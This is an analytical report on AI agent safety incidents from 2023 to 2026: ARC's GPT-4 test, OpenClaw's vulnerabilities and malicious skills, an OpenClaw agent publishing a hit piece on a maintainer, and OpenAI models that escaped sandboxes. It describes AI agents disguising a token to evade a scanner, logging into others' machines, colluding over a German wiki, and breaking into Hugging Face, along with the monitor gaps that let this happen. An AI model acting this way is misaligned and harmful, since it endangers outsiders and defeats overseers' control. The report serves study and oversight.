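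The test was imperfect evidence about the released product because OpenAI kept working on GPT-4 after giving ARC access. The released version later completed three more of the 12 tasks than the early one. Better scaffolds could also improve the same model's performance. Kinniment and colleagues therefore advised evaluators to consider the strongest agent anyone might build on a model, and did not think their results gave good assurance about the next generation.

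Some LessWrong readers thought the test itself was reckless, because ARC used ordinary cloud servers and involved a worker who did not know about the experiment. ARC's defenders replied that OpenAI was about to release the same model to the public with much less supervision. This is a fair defense of the GPT-4 test, but it would not justify the same setup for a model that might outwit its supervisor.

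### Is it better to release weak agents early?

In April 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in a blog essay, *On AutoGPT*, that the sudden spread of agents was a good thing. He would have preferred that nobody turn language models into agents, but he thought people obviously would, for money or for fun. If they waited, models would keep improving, and someone would eventually wrap a very capable model in a scaffold and produce a dangerous agent overnight. Mowshowitz called this stored-up risk an "agent overhang". If people built agents straight away, the agents would get stronger gradually, and early failures could serve as warnings while they still did little damage.

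The early agents were weak. Mowshowitz said Auto-GPT had so far accomplished "absolutely nothing", though he allowed that some people found it useful for market research. It lost track of its goal, got stuck in loops and left tasks half-finished. He suggested more deliberate experiments, such as putting an agent in an online game with a goal like collecting gold and watching whether it tried to take over. He said this would stop being safe once an agent could persuade the human players to help it outside the game.

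Other people worried that somebody might build something dangerous, by accident or on purpose. One commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* had been imagining complicated ways for an AI to deceive its makers, and realised from ChaosGPT that "some idiot" would just tell a future version to destroy the world. Another wanted ChaosGPT's author prosecuted. A third expected no law against such agents until something bad had happened, because any politician who proposed one would look ridiculous. A fourth compared the agent to a boulder rolled down a hill, and said the law on reckless endangerment probably applied already if it might hurt somebody.

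Both sides agreed that ChaosGPT was harmless. Their disagreement depends partly on how smoothly agents improve. Mowshowitz's argument works if each generation fails a little more seriously than the last, so that people have time to react. Ozyrus's commenter expected sudden jumps, in which case people could learn little about the next agent from a harmless one in April. Mowshowitz also expected large jumps as developers improved the scaffolds, but he thought they would be smaller if people started early.

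The other half of the argument is that agents were coming anyway, and the investment in them supports him. Kahn reported that Adept and Inflection, two companies developing AI assistants, had already raised $415 million and $225 million. With that much money invested, hobbyists could hardly have prevented agents by keeping their code private. The code they released may still have drawn more people into the field sooner, but it is hard to tell how large that effect was.

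### What happened afterwards

Mowshowitz made a long list of predictions and warned that many would soon look silly. He expected that agents would not produce a string of major incidents or major achievements in the short term, which was about right for 2023. He also expected that by the end of that year somebody would have set an agent loose on the internet with no way for people to shut it down. There is less evidence that this happened. In the comments on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, somebody had predicted an internet full of such bots within a year, and a later reply was "Did this happen? At least not obviously." Another commenter later wrote that progress had been a bit slower than they had expected.

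Agents eventually became common, and in 2026 an OpenAI prototype took part in a real break-in. Scaffolds now change so fast that a secret design would soon be outdated. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* notes that new models come months apart, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes has several releases in a day.

Mowshowitz was right that the first public agents would reveal problems with little harm. Within a week of Auto-GPT's release, it was clear that some users would switch off the approval step and give an agent the worst goal they could think of. There is less evidence that developers did much with the warning, since Staufer and colleagues still found large gaps in what developers disclose about safety. Mowshowitz had also predicted that if testers found something alarming in a stronger model, its developer would most likely add some safeguards and release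 it anyway. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is an exception.

Approval steps also fail, particularly when they exist only as an instruction to the model. Willison quotes a user who told OpenClaw, a personal agent, to "confirm before acting" and then had to run to the computer to stop it from deleting an inbox.

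## OpenClaw, a personal prototype that became widely used software

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, built OpenClaw as a prototype agent for his own use. He published it within a week of starting and made no promise to hold it back. He called it an experiment, which left users to judge the risks themselves. Within three months it was one of the most popular projects on GitHub, and most of its protections were added after people had already started using it.

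### From first commit to 196,000 stars

Steinberger sold his previous company for around €100 million in 2021 and then took up the agent as a "fun project", according to Vindobona's *From Vienna to Silicon Valley* (2026). Willison (2026) dates the first commit (a saved change to the code) to 25 November 2025. The program was first called WhatsApp Relay. Willison later used the project's history to trace its other names, which were Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot from 27 January and OpenClaw from 30 January.

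A trademark dispute over the old name, which played on Anthropic's Claude, prompted the first name change that month. According to *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026), scammers used the confusion to launch a fake cryptocurrency under the old name. Its value reached $16 million before Steinberger disowned it and the price collapsed.

The project became popular in late January, after a post on the technology forum Hacker News. By 15 February, 600 people had contributed code and the project had 196,000 stars, bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. Stars measure attention better than use. *Agents Unleashed*, an article on the craze, puts installations in the millions, but outsiders cannot easily check that figure because the program runs on users' own machines.

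Other people soon built on OpenClaw without needing Steinberger's permission. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network on which only agents were supposed to post, and within a week users had directed more than a million agents to open accounts. The agents wrote manifestos, life stories and spam. Binns thought most of this writing imitated forum posts in the models' training data. Moltbook exposed millions of API keys, the secret codes that let a program use somebody's paid account.

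### What the agent could do, and what users had to decide

OpenClaw is a scaffold, and the user supplies the model. A program called the Gateway runs in the background on the user's computer and connects the model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp. When the user sends it a message, the agent can read and write files, operate a web browser, send emails and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Shell commands can do almost anything the user could do at the keyboard.

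The agent also acts without waiting for a message. By default it wakes every 30 minutes, reads a checklist and decides whether anything needs doing. It keeps its memory in plain text files, including one with rules for its behaviour, and can edit these files. The design that Ozyrus kept private in 2022 had much the same features.

UNU Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026) repeats several users' stories about what their agents did. One agent negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while its owner slept. Another, without being asked, disputed an insurer's refusal to pay. These are anecdotes, but they show why people wanted an agent with such wide permissions.

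Each user had to make several decisions that a company would normally make for its customers:

- which model to use, including small models that are easier to trick;
- which accounts, files and passwords the agent could reach;
- who could send it messages;
- whether it had to ask before running a command, and whether it ran in a sandbox;
- which add-ons to install.

### How Steinberger released it

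Steinberger published the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. By 26 August 2026, users had made about 81,000 copies on GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

OpenClaw's default settings, as described in its May 2026 security documentation, strictly limit who can reach the agent. The Gateway accepts connections only from the same computer and requires a password or token, and the agent ignores messages from strangers until its owner approves them. The defaults place far fewer limits on what the agent can do. It runs shell commands without asking, and the sandbox is off unless the user turns it on. The maintainers describe the lack of an approval step for shell commands as a deliberate choice for people who run their own agent.

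The same documentation calls OpenClaw "both a product and an experiment" and says that no setup is perfectly secure. An earlier version described giving an agent shell access as "spicy". One maintainer warned on the project's chat server that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for people who did not understand the command line. Users could ignore these warnings, as they could Auto-GPT's.

**Vulnerability reports.** Researchers report flaws to the maintainers through GitHub, and the maintainers publish an advisory (a public notice of the flaw) or close the report. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger counted 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, they published 14.

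Two research papers counted the advisories independently. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found 470 by 15 April, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found 602 by 15 May, both consistent with Steinberger's count of published advisories. The number he calls invalid depends on the maintainers' judgement, and "invalid" does not always mean harmless. The maintainers usually close reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, unless the attack also breaks through one of the program's documented boundaries. Yet they acknowledge that prompt injection is unsolved and that a web page or email can carry an attack even if only the owner can message the agent.

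An OpenClaw skill is a small package of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches the agent a task such as managing a calendar. Anyone could publish skills on ClawHub, the project's public directory. Installing one gives a stranger's instructions access to the agent's tools and data.

Steinberger admitted, according to Vindobona, that he had at first put "trust instead of security". Before the rush in late January, users relied mainly on the fact that the program ran locally and on their own caution. The main additions came later:

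| When (2026) | What the project added |
|---|---|
| From 31 January | Published security advisories |
| By 18 February | Automatic scanning of skills |
| By 24 February | Stricter default settings |
| By May | Sign-off for each release, and automated tests of every proposed change |
| July | A foundation with paid staff |

### Exposed installations

Some users made their agent reachable from the public internet, where strangers could try to take control of it. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 such installations. More than 30,000 had serious security risks, and attackers could have taken over more than 15,000 through known flaws. If all three figures describe the same set of machines, about 3% were vulnerable to takeover through known flaws.

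The paper takes these measurements from other sources. An exposed installation has not necessarily been broken into, so the figures are better evidence of how many people set the program up badly than of how many were harmed as a result.

Steinberger and Binns disagree about the cause. Steinberger argues that the recommended setup keeps the Gateway on the user's own machine or a private network, so users who expose it have chosen to do so. Binns wrote on 3 February that OpenClaw left systems open to the public "without a few small tweaks". Stricter defaults arrived later that month, so Steinberger's argument fits later versions better than the one most early users installed. Local installations were also at risk. In January researchers disclosed a flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that let an attacker take over an installation if its user followed one malicious link.

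### Malicious skills

On 1 February Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that Koi linked 335 of these to a single campaign. Almost all of the malicious skills may therefore have come from one group.

TechInformed reported that Snyk, another security company, scanned 3,984 skills and found critical flaws that exposed passwords or keys in 283 of them. Snyk's number mostly concerns a different problem, since a careless author can leak a user's password without meaning harm. Both companies sell security products, so they have an interest in alarming results. Their reports also count packages, which gives little idea of how many people installed one or lost anything.

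Soon after the problem became public, the project arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, to check every skill. According to OpenClaw's announcement, an AI model reads the whole package and summarises what the code does. The directory approves a skill that looks harmless, adds a warning to a suspicious one and blocks a malicious one. It rescans every skill daily in case an author changes it.

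Steinberger and his partners admitted that the scanner would miss some attacks, because a skill can contain harmful instructions in ordinary English, with no malicious code to detect. The scanner also wrongly marked some skills as suspicious, and the team handled around 460 appeals from their authors in one month that spring.

Earlier action was most feasible on ClawHub, the skill directory that the project ran. Steinberger could not control copies of OpenClaw on other people's computers, but the project could have reviewed skills before listing them. Reviewing them would have slowed the directory's growth, and a lone developer could not have read thousands of packages. He could still have opened the directory with a short list of skills he had checked.

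### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers had received so much poor code from AI agents that they began to require a human in the loop who could show that they understood any new code. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes a post in which Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, explained this policy.

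In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered Matplotlib a minor performance improvement. Shambaugh closed the request, a step he considered routine. Willison reported on 12 February that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh and accusing him of prejudice. The agent later backed down and apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

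Shambaugh concluded in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog, The Shamblog, that the agent had acted autonomously and had tried to shame him into accepting its code. The agent's operator came forward anonymously that month and described it as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source software. Because the operator is anonymous, outsiders cannot easily check how much direction the agent received.

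The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the real one, with its own accounts. Security experts recommend this precaution. It kept the operator's files safe but didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish through its accounts. To protect other people, the sandbox would have had to limit what the agent could post, or hold each post until a person had read it.

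A company would also have found it harder to stop this agent from outside than to stop the early GPT-4 agents, because the operator switched between several companies' models. OpenClaw can also use models that run on the user's own computer.

### What a maintainer can and cannot prevent

Steinberger holds that OpenClaw is for one trusted person per agent. If the owner lets other people give it instructions, those people share its access to files and accounts, which he regards as part of the design. In a talk that AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* summarises, he said the main danger comes from any powerful agent's combined ability to see private data, read text from strangers, and send messages out. Removing any of these abilities would make the agent safer but less useful, so he thinks users have to understand what they have allowed.

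Steinberger applied this reasoning to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February 2026 in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and recorded serious failures. He objected that the researchers had given the agents administrator powers, disabled guardrails, allowed broad shell access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as normal. He has a point about the administrator powers and guardrails. But according to the project's documentation from May, an ordinary installation also had broad shell access and no sandbox.

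In *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, another post on OpenClaw's blog, he argues against asking users to approve every command, because the requests arrive faster than anyone can read them and users turn the prompts off after a few minutes. His team is experimenting with software that asks only when a command does not seem to fit the task. His reasoning is a good argument against constant prompts, but a weaker one against a sandbox, which limits the agent without asking the user anything. The obstacle to a sandbox is inconvenience, and users complained when the maintainers tightened the agent's access to files.

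A maintainer of open software cannot recall copies, change the settings on a stranger's computer or stop a misbehaving agent. But most people keep the default settings, so a maintainer who chooses them decides for nearly every new user. Steinberger could have required operators to turn on an agent's ability to publish freely, though he could not have stopped a determined operator from doing so. It is reasonable to hold maintainers responsible for the defaults and for any directory they run, and operators responsible for the permissions they add and for watching the agent.

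### The case for open development

Steinberger argues that openness made OpenClaw safer quickly. Companies that wanted to use it contributed staff, including engineers from NVIDIA and full-time maintainers from Tencent. The team also turns past flaws into automatic checks that catch the same mistake if it returns, and had 148 of these checks by May. Users can keep their data on their own machines and change models if they distrust a provider.

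The public record partly supports this. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* traced 472 of the 602 advisories to the code change that fixed the flaw. Steinberger also says the number of new reports has dropped significantly. Published advisories fell less sharply, from about six a day up to 15 April to just over four a day in the following month, though publication lags behind reporting. Outsiders can check such claims only because the project publishes its advisories. A closed agent with just as many flaws might look safer, so the large total is weak evidence that OpenClaw is worse than its commercial rivals.

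Critics are more concerned with the people who use it. *The Clawdbot / Moltbot / OpenClaw Fiasco* (2026), from SecureMac, which sells security software, compares running OpenClaw to handing someone your unlocked phone and advises people who do not need such an agent yet to wait. Some companies restricted its use, and in March the Chinese government limited it at state agencies and state-owned enterprises. A published fix also protects only those who install it, while attackers can study the accompanying advisory to find people who have not.

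Having many contributors also doesn't guarantee many careful reviewers. Some people submitted hundreds of changes at once with automated tools. Others copied existing submissions to collect accepted changes, which the maintainers had treated as a sign of trust. Much of the expert help came because OpenClaw was already famous. An equally open agent with 200 users might not attract engineers from NVIDIA.

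Openness seems to have improved OpenClaw's code faster than Steinberger could have alone. It helped early users less, since they ran the program before the fixes existed, and it hardly helped Shambaugh, who had never installed it.

### The foundation

Steinberger announced on 15 February that he was joining OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the project's server had been costing him up to $10,000 a month. He wrote on his personal blog, steipete, that he wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use", and that this would need much more thought about safety. He planned to move OpenClaw to an independent foundation.

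The foundation opened in July 2026 as an American non-profit, with Red Hat, a business software company, among its founding members. The University of Michigan is its largest donor. In its announcement, OpenClaw named six engineers on the foundation's first full-time staff and promised to keep the MIT licence. Paid staff matter for security because volunteers had struggled to get through about 16 reports a day, many apparently written by AI.

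The foundation's independence is harder to judge. It describes itself as neutral ground for every AI company, and its maintainers come from several of them. But OpenAI is a major donor and employs Steinberger, who leads a team there that works on OpenClaw. According to the announcement, "Peter keeps making the calls".

By September the maintainers had extended support from a single owner to a team whose members trust one another. OpenClaw's current documentation still rules out sharing one agent among people who might attack each other, and recommends separate installations with separate passwords instead.

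## An OpenAI model that published its own result, 2026

In spring 2026, OpenAI had a model that only its own staff could use. During a test, the model posted one of its research results on GitHub, against its instructions. OpenAI disclosed this on 20 July in a blog post, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

OpenAI designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. In May the company announced that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI said it limited and monitored internal use of the model.

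### Two sets of instructions

The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in training a small language model. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) explains the rules of the track that counts training steps. Everyone trains the same 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on the same data. Participants may change only the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a few related settings. Whoever reaches a target score in the fewest steps holds the record.

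OpenAI's model found a better schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. Training usually ends with a cooldown, during which the learning rate shrinks. The model's method, PowerCool, used a power law to shrink it. A typical power-law cooldown multiplies the starting rate by r^p, where r is the fraction of the cooldown remaining and p is a number the developer picks. Halfway through the cooldown, the rate is 50% of its starting value if p is 1, which makes it fall in a straight line, and about 44% if p is 1.2.

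OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Under the contest's instructions, participants submit results on GitHub as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. The model could not obey both. It followed the contest's instructions, got past the sandbox's block on outside access, and opened pull request 287 on the public project.

A new employee would probably have known which instruction to follow, because the contest's organiser was explaining how to enter and had no say in whether OpenAI entered. But a language model receives both instructions as text and has to work out from their content which one takes priority. Attackers exploit the same weakness in prompt injection, though nobody was attacking here.

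OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Forgetting could explain why the model chose GitHub, but it explains less well why the model then spent an hour finding a way past the block. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub step when they could not get out of the sandbox, so the sandbox had contained them partly because they stopped trying.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had welcomed the weak agents of 2023, wrote on his blog, thezvi, that he doubted forgetting was the real problem. He thought the model had prioritized finishing its task over what its users clearly wanted.

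### Why OpenAI could not take the result back

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request. Closing a pull request on GitHub rejects the proposed change but normally leaves the page readable, and several participants had already seen it. Six successive records, from 3030 steps down to 2890, cite pull request 287.

A competitor's model set one of the six records. Prime Intellect, a company that works on automated AI research, had spent two weeks running two programming agents on the contest, one with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Both agents could read the project's current pull requests. According to OpenAI, Opus saw pull request 287, used its discoveries in its own entry and credited the source. By 14 May Opus held the record at 2930 steps.

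The leak also made it harder to compare agents with people on the speedrun. METR (2026) regards the speedrun as interesting evidence of how much agents can speed up AI research, because its public history allows that comparison. Prime Intellect compared Opus with a "human baseline" of 2990 steps, but OpenAI lists that record among the six that cite its model's work. Prime Intellect also concluded that its agents struggled to find new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. That may be true of the two agents it ran, but at least one of the ideas available to them came from another AI system.

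A faster way to train a tiny model does no obvious harm, and the other participants benefited from it. If the model had posted a password or an unfixed security flaw, OpenAI could have closed the page just as quickly, but readers would still have had the information. A developer that lists the people who know each secret, as Conjecture did, would now have to add to that list any agent that can read the secret and might reach the internet.

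### The pause and the new safeguards

In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved in private submissions, and it tried to recover their solutions from the evaluation system. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a login token. The model then disguised the token to get around the scanner, and stated this purpose openly in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

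OpenAI paused internal access because of incidents like these. It then turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also made the model's actions in long sessions easier for users to inspect.

The main addition was a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions. Many older controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. Opening a pull request is routine for a programming agent, so such a control might well allow it. A monitor that can also see the instruction to use only Slack and the hour of attempts to get past a block has much stronger grounds for flagging it.

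When the new monitor finds something suspicious, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This relies on users to look carefully. They may tire of frequent alerts, as OpenClaw's users did, and OpenAI has been tuning its monitor to interrupt less often. A user who wants the result may also be a poor judge of risks to people outside the company.

### The replay test

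Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed what it calls "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards on. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity.

OpenAI does not give the number of replays, and if it was small, the result could be largely due to luck. A monitor that missed one serious action in ten would still have about a 12% chance of catching all of 20 such actions (0.9^20). Its chance of catching all of 100 would be less than 0.01%.

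The replays also covered only known kinds of failure, which OpenAI had already used to build its new tests. They are better evidence that the safeguards would catch similar failures than that they would catch new kinds. The comparison with the original incidents is also approximate, because OpenAI could not rebuild each situation exactly and the model did not always repeat the same action.

OpenAI gives three examples of the low-severity actions that the safeguards missed:

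- The model started a session of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, with a setting that skips the usual safety checks, although it did not need that setting.
- It noticed that a resource had disappeared and, without good reason, logged into other machines belonging to the user it was working for. It also tried machines belonging to other employees, but failed to get in.
- It ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect.

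In the last two examples, the damage was small partly because something other than the model limited it, as Mowshowitz pointed out about the timeout. A rating based on what the model attempted might have been higher, and would be better evidence of what a more capable model could do.

OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards". Mowshowitz took this to mean that OpenAI had probably seen some less serious circumvention.

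### Does limited use find what tests miss?

OpenAI concludes from the case that no set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do in real use. It therefore recommends that a developer first give the model to a few users, watch it closely and be ready to stop it. Each failure can then become a test the model must pass before more people get access.

The pause supports this, because a developer that cared only about speed would have kept the model running. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured the behaviour, and the company paused the model after internal use revealed it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that no law required OpenAI to do anything about the model. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said the company had taken down a "well loved system" at the expense of its own progress.

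The GitHub submission is a less clear example because it happened during what OpenAI calls an internal evaluation. The evaluation was still a test, though it measured research ability rather than safety. OpenAI could have given the model the same task with an imitation of GitHub, on a machine without internet access, much as METR's overseers stood in for the outside world in 2023. But testers can only imitate situations they think of, and employees who use a model for their own work will give it problems no tester would have invented. Limited internal use is therefore a sensible stage after long tests in a sealed environment, but a poor replacement for them.

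OpenAI's approach also makes the first users part of the test. Its staff worked with the model before the company had suitable safeguards for it. OpenAI can warn its staff and ask for their consent, but the people who run the speedrun had not agreed to take part in an OpenAI experiment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whom Transformer interviewed, compared such incidents to an aeroplane on a test flight that crashes onto people who were not passengers.

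Learning from failures also requires the developer to notice them, preferably as they happen. Mowshowitz asked why OpenAI's earlier monitoring had caught the incident only afterwards. He also noted that models have mostly escaped to report that they had finished a task, which makes the escape easy to spot. A model that escaped for another reason might not reveal that it had done so.

Later events made this worry more concrete. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board for getting around restrictions, and that two outside researchers found the agents' 15,000 edits by searching the internet. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July.

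Mowshowitz's main objection is that OpenAI mostly got better at catching the model's attempts and did much less to stop the model from making them. He accepts that gradual deployment works if the developer uses each failure to find the underlying fault. If the developer only blocks the latest route, a more capable model will find others. He also raised the possibility that OpenAI should have abandoned the training run and started again, since further training might teach the model to hide its behaviour, but he conceded that this currently seems an unreasonably high standard.

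OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions. It reports that better scores on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but gives no figures. If the model disobeyed mainly because it forgot its instructions, the training should help a great deal, but if it remembered them and carried on regardless, most of the protection comes from the monitor. OpenAI could help show which is the case by publishing how often the model attempted forbidden actions before and after the training, whether or not the monitor caught them.

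### Relying on OpenAI's account

Nearly everything outsiders know about the pause comes from OpenAI, which decided when to stop the model, designed the test for bringing it back and graded the result. In its post, OpenAI does not give dates for the submission, the pause or the return, or say how many employees had access. The account is more believable because it includes some unflattering details, such as the six records that cite the leaked work. Anyone can check those records on GitHub, but outsiders cannot check the replays.

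The disclosure also came late, at least 10 weeks after the submission according to Transformer, which notes that OpenAI had celebrated the same model's mathematics in May without mentioning the misbehaviour. According to Fortune, OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in September that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

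In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, which Mowshowitz described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people there for four months. They will examine, among other claims, OpenAI's statement that its models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". The long-running model had already disguised a token to get past a scanner, so if Apollo's review covers that model, its conclusion will depend on what counts as subversion.

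Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Transluce, another of the four, will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

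## The OpenAI prototype that reached Hugging Face's systems

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published its account of the GitHub submission, its staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never offered to customers. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes the model as a "research model prototype that was not intended for release".

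Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the prototype, but agents in OpenAI's tests still ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests.

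### What OpenAI built the prototype for

The prototype was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI trained the prototype to persist longer at hard tasks and to collaborate better with other agents. Both abilities are useful in a product because a customer may want several agents to share a job that takes days.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called the prototype "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that the company planned to release it to customers. A week later the company added that the model was "never intended for public release". OpenAI may have chosen the wrong word in the first post, but outsiders have only its statement as evidence that it never planned a release.

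Even if OpenAI never meant to release this model, it could have used it to build others. When it shut the prototype down, it also stopped work on "derivative models", so such models evidently existed. A developer can also use an unreleased model to generate training data for a product. The outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) note in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the company would have used this prototype that way.

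### The evaluation and its isolation

OpenAI was testing the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure skill at hacking. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, which proves the attack worked.

OpenAI's products include classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The company switched them off for the test to find out the most its models could do. This is reasonable, since measuring hacking skill with the safeguards on may underestimate what a model could do if somebody removed them. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

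With the classifiers off, isolation was the main protection for everyone outside OpenAI. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access, and an internal service supplied any software packages it needed. OpenAI also intended the agents not to communicate with one another. But agents got past the network isolation, communicated with one another and reached the public internet.

The number of users was small, but the July runs launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, according to Wijk and colleagues. About 1,200 of them communicated with one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the attackers were at most 3.5% of the total.

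Rare behaviour becomes likely at that scale. If, for illustration, one agent in 10,000 would start an unauthorised channel to the others, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents does so is 1 − 0.9999^20000, or about 86%. The same calculation applies to the unilateralist's curse, except that here one developer ran all the agents. A laboratory that runs thousands of copies of an unreleased agent cannot rely on the usual argument that the agent will fail less often because fewer people use it.

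### From the first warning to the last shutdown

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission | Took no step that ended the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
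| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline and repaired it |
| 7 July | The repaired service was back in use | Resumed the hacking evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, without knowing whose model was responsible | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
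| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders linked their agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation; told the public the next day |
| 23–25 July | Responders reported that they had shut down all work using the prototype's model family | Locked the weights, then stopped all training and use of the prototype and its derivatives |
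| 29 July | Responders had found another saved version of a model from the same family | Shut it down |

The delays were as follows:

- The attack began about 46 days after the first observation, 14 days after the June alert and six days after the discovery of 5 July.
- OpenAI's alert came eight days after the attack began. It took nine days to make the link to Hugging Face, including four after Hugging Face's announcement.
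- Shutting down the last known version took another nine days.

Agents set off the alert on 19 July when they went on from Hugging Face to attack OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. By then, Hugging Face's investigators had already found traces that pointed to OpenAI, so somebody might have made the connection even without the alert.

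Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the earlier episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Part of the problem was that the information was split among different people. One team had seen the agents communicating in May, and on-call staff saw it again in June, but the leaders who handled the compromise in July did not know about it or did not see its importance. They treated the problem as a flaw in a service, which they repaired.

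The June decision is hard to judge because OpenAI does not give the reason for it. Staff who run a hacking test expect to see hacking, and they may have taken the alert for a side effect of the test. But the responders had found agents using an internal service to move through the network, which was not part of any task. OpenAI would have lost some time and computing power by stopping the run.

The May delay may also have changed the model, because OpenAI was training the prototype during the weeks when agents had this unintended access. OpenAI later found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one training run that contributed to the prototype. Some agents solved tasks this way and received a reward, which made the behaviour more likely. A developer that ignores an escape during training therefore risks teaching the model to escape.

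### The product safeguards that the prototype lacked

After the incident, OpenAI examined whether the safeguards in its products would have caught or prevented the agents' actions.

| Safeguard | During the July evaluation | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests | Off on purpose | They would have flagged the high-risk actions |
| Standing instructions to stay within bounds, and the rest of the product's scaffold | Replaced by lighter, general instructions | Attempts to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold |
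| A second model that reviews risky actions before they run | Absent | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning | Not running on this evaluation | It would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in |

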